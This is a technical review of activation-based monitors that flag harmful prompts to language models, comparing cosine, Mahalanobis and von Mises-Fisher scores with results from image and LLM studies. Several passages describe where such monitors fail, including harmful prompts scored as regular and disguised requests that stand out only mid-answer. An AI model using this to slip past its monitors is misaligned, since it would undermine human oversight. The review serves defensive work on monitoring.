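The vMF score beat Mahalanobis distance by a wide margin on everyday photographs, but SIREN's training accounts for some of that margin. That training also raised the nearest-neighbour AUROC from 0.622 to 0.782. Once the objects were on the sphere, the nearest-neighbour score beat the vMF score in both settings, perhaps because it doesn't assume round clusters. Du used spheres of only 16 or 64 dimensions and reports that too many dimensions made training unstable.

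Anudeep and Sundaresan, who built MARVEL, a detector for unfamiliar medical images, give another reason to ignore an activation's norm. When some classes are much more common than others, the norm often reflects how common an activation's class is, so a classifier that uses norms favours the common classes. If the same happened in language models, a positional monitor could treat a request differently just because its topic or language was rare. On three medical collections, MARVEL reduced the share of unfamiliar images it missed by 8% to 37% compared with earlier methods. But it also combines several classifiers and trains one of them on examples of outliers, so these figures don't show how much normalising contributed.

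Rare classes may also need more than one cluster, or fewer clusters than common classes. *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) changes the number of vMF clusters during training by splitting a cluster that is much more spread out than others in its class and removing one that lies too close to another class. A monitor fitted only on benign prompts could use the splitting rule but not the removal rule, which requires a second class.

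Nearly all of this evidence comes from image models, and SIREN, MARVEL and the method with changing clusters use models trained to place images on a sphere. We are assuming that the results apply to language-model activations. The image detectors also had far more data. Müller and Hein estimated their covariance from over a million labelled images, whereas LatentBiopsy used 200 benign prompts. If Müller and Hein's explanation does carry over, normalising should help a Mahalanobis monitor more in Gemma, where norms are erratic, than in Llama or Qwen.

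### Unfamiliar text in language models

*How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) directly compares cosine and Mahalanobis scores on the last token's activation in LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. In one test, half of the types of question that customers ask a bank were familiar and the other half were not. With plenty of familiar examples, the two scores performed almost equally well. Cosine had an AUROC of 0.891 in the smallest model and 0.956 in the largest, compared with 0.896 and 0.951 for Mahalanobis distance.

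The scores differed much more when examples were scarce. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on the familiar questions and varied the number of examples of each type:

| Examples per type of question | Cosine | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.905 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.962 | 0.863 |
| 10 | 0.968 | 0.937 |
| All | 0.964 | 0.958 |

With one example per type, every example is its own class mean, so the covariance is zero and Mahalanobis distance can't distinguish anything. Cosine needs only a direction for each type. The number of examples also affected fine-tuning, but the cosine scores show that the activations were still informative. A developer with few benign prompts may do better with cosine, even if Mahalanobis distance would catch more outliers with enough data.

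Liu and colleagues seem to overstate the case when they credit cosine's success to LLaMA's activations being isotropic, or spread evenly in all directions. The average cosine between two of the banking questions was 0.55, lower than the 0.999 they measured in RoBERTa, an older model, but far from the value near zero that evenly spread directions would give. They did not test Euclidean distance, or Mahalanobis distance on normalised activations, and none of their tests involved harmful requests.

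### Directional models that allow for outliers

A standard vMF is fitted to every benign prompt in its training data, including unusual ones. If 5% of the activations in the earlier 1,024-dimensional example pointed in random directions, the estimated concentration would fall from 960 to about 860. The lower concentration wouldn't change how a one-class vMF ranks prompts, but it would change the model's probabilities and could affect a comparison between two classes.

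Punzo, Bekker and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling and detecting mild and gross anomalies in circular data*, address this problem for directions on a circle, such as those of wind or moving animals. They combine three distributions:

$$f(u) = (1-\delta_C-\delta_U)\,f_{\mu,\kappa}(u) + \delta_C\,f_{\mu,\kappa/\eta}(u) + \delta_U\,\frac{1}{2\pi}.$$

The core, $f_{\mu,\kappa}$, describes regular observations. It can be, for example, a von Mises distribution, which is the vMF on a circle. A wider distribution, with the same mean but a concentration $\eta$ times lower, describes mild anomalies. The last part, a uniform distribution over all directions, describes gross anomalies, such as recording errors. The weights $\delta_C$ and $\delta_U$ are the shares of mild and gross anomalies.

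For each observation, the model gives the probability that it came from each part. Suppose 90% of observations are regular, 8% are mild anomalies and 2% are gross ones, with $\kappa = 10$ and $\eta = 5$. An observation 20° from the mean has a 94% chance of being regular. At 60°, it is most likely a mild anomaly (59%), and at 180°, a gross one (81%). When the model is refitted, observations that are probably anomalies have little influence on the core.

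The same idea works on a sphere, and Punzo and colleagues mention an earlier version that adds a wider component to the vMF. In 1,024 dimensions it would need only three more parameters than an ordinary vMF. Suppose the core has a concentration of 960, as in the earlier example, and the wider component has half that. On a circle the two would overlap around the same centre, but in 1,024 dimensions they form separate rings, with typical cosines of about 0.6 and 0.4. With the same weights as before, the model would classify nearly every prompt with a cosine above 0.5 as regular, those between 0.2 and 0.5 as mild anomalies and those below 0.2 as gross ones.

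The harmful prompt in the earlier example, whose cosine fell only from 0.6 to 0.575, would count as regular. The uniform component would also account for few prompts, because a large shared mean keeps the cosines of almost all prompts well above 0.2 unless the developer centres the activations first. Real outliers are unlikely to scatter evenly around the benign mean. Prompts in an unfamiliar language, for example, would probably shift in a common direction. A useful model would need components with their own mean directions, or with more spread along some axes than others. The developer would also need enough unusual benign prompts to fit them.

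### Unfamiliar does not mean harmful

A monitor that is good at detecting unfamiliar text can be bad at detecting harm. In another test, Liu and colleagues used sentences from film reviews as the familiar text and took the unfamiliar text from collections with other purposes, such as trivia questions and translation. With a threshold that let 95% of the reviews pass in the smallest LLaMA model, the cosine score let through only 0.6% of the other texts, and Mahalanobis distance let through none. This is nearly perfect outlier detection, but a safety monitor that worked this way would raise false alarms on almost all of these ordinary texts.

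Long documents can cause false alarms even in monitors trained on harmful examples, as happened with one of the Gemini probes. Harmful requests can also look ordinary. In the TrajGuard tests, disguised harmful requests often stood out only once the model began to answer.

A monitor's false alarms could fall mostly on a small group of users who write in a language missing from its fitting data. Suppose 3% of benign requests are in such a language, and the monitor flags 90% of these and 1% of the rest. The overall false-alarm rate is then 3.7%, and nearly three-quarters of the false alarms affect that 3% of requests. To measure this in a real monitor, a developer could translate the same harmful and benign prompts into several languages. If both kinds moved equally far from the benign centroid, the monitor would be reacting to the language. A linear monitor might avoid those alarms, but the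 developer would also need to check that it still ranked the translated harmful prompts above the benign ones.

Operators could also use one score for harm and another for unfamiliarity. A request with a high harm score would go to review as usual. One with a low harm score but a very unusual activation would go to a slower text classifier instead of being blocked, because the harm score is less reliable that far from its training data. In the language example, this would send about 3.7% of benign requests to the classifier. The unfamiliarity score could be a Mahalanobis distance on normalised activations, if the developer has enough benign prompts to estimate the covariance. This setup would still miss a harmful request that has a low harm score and looks familiar.
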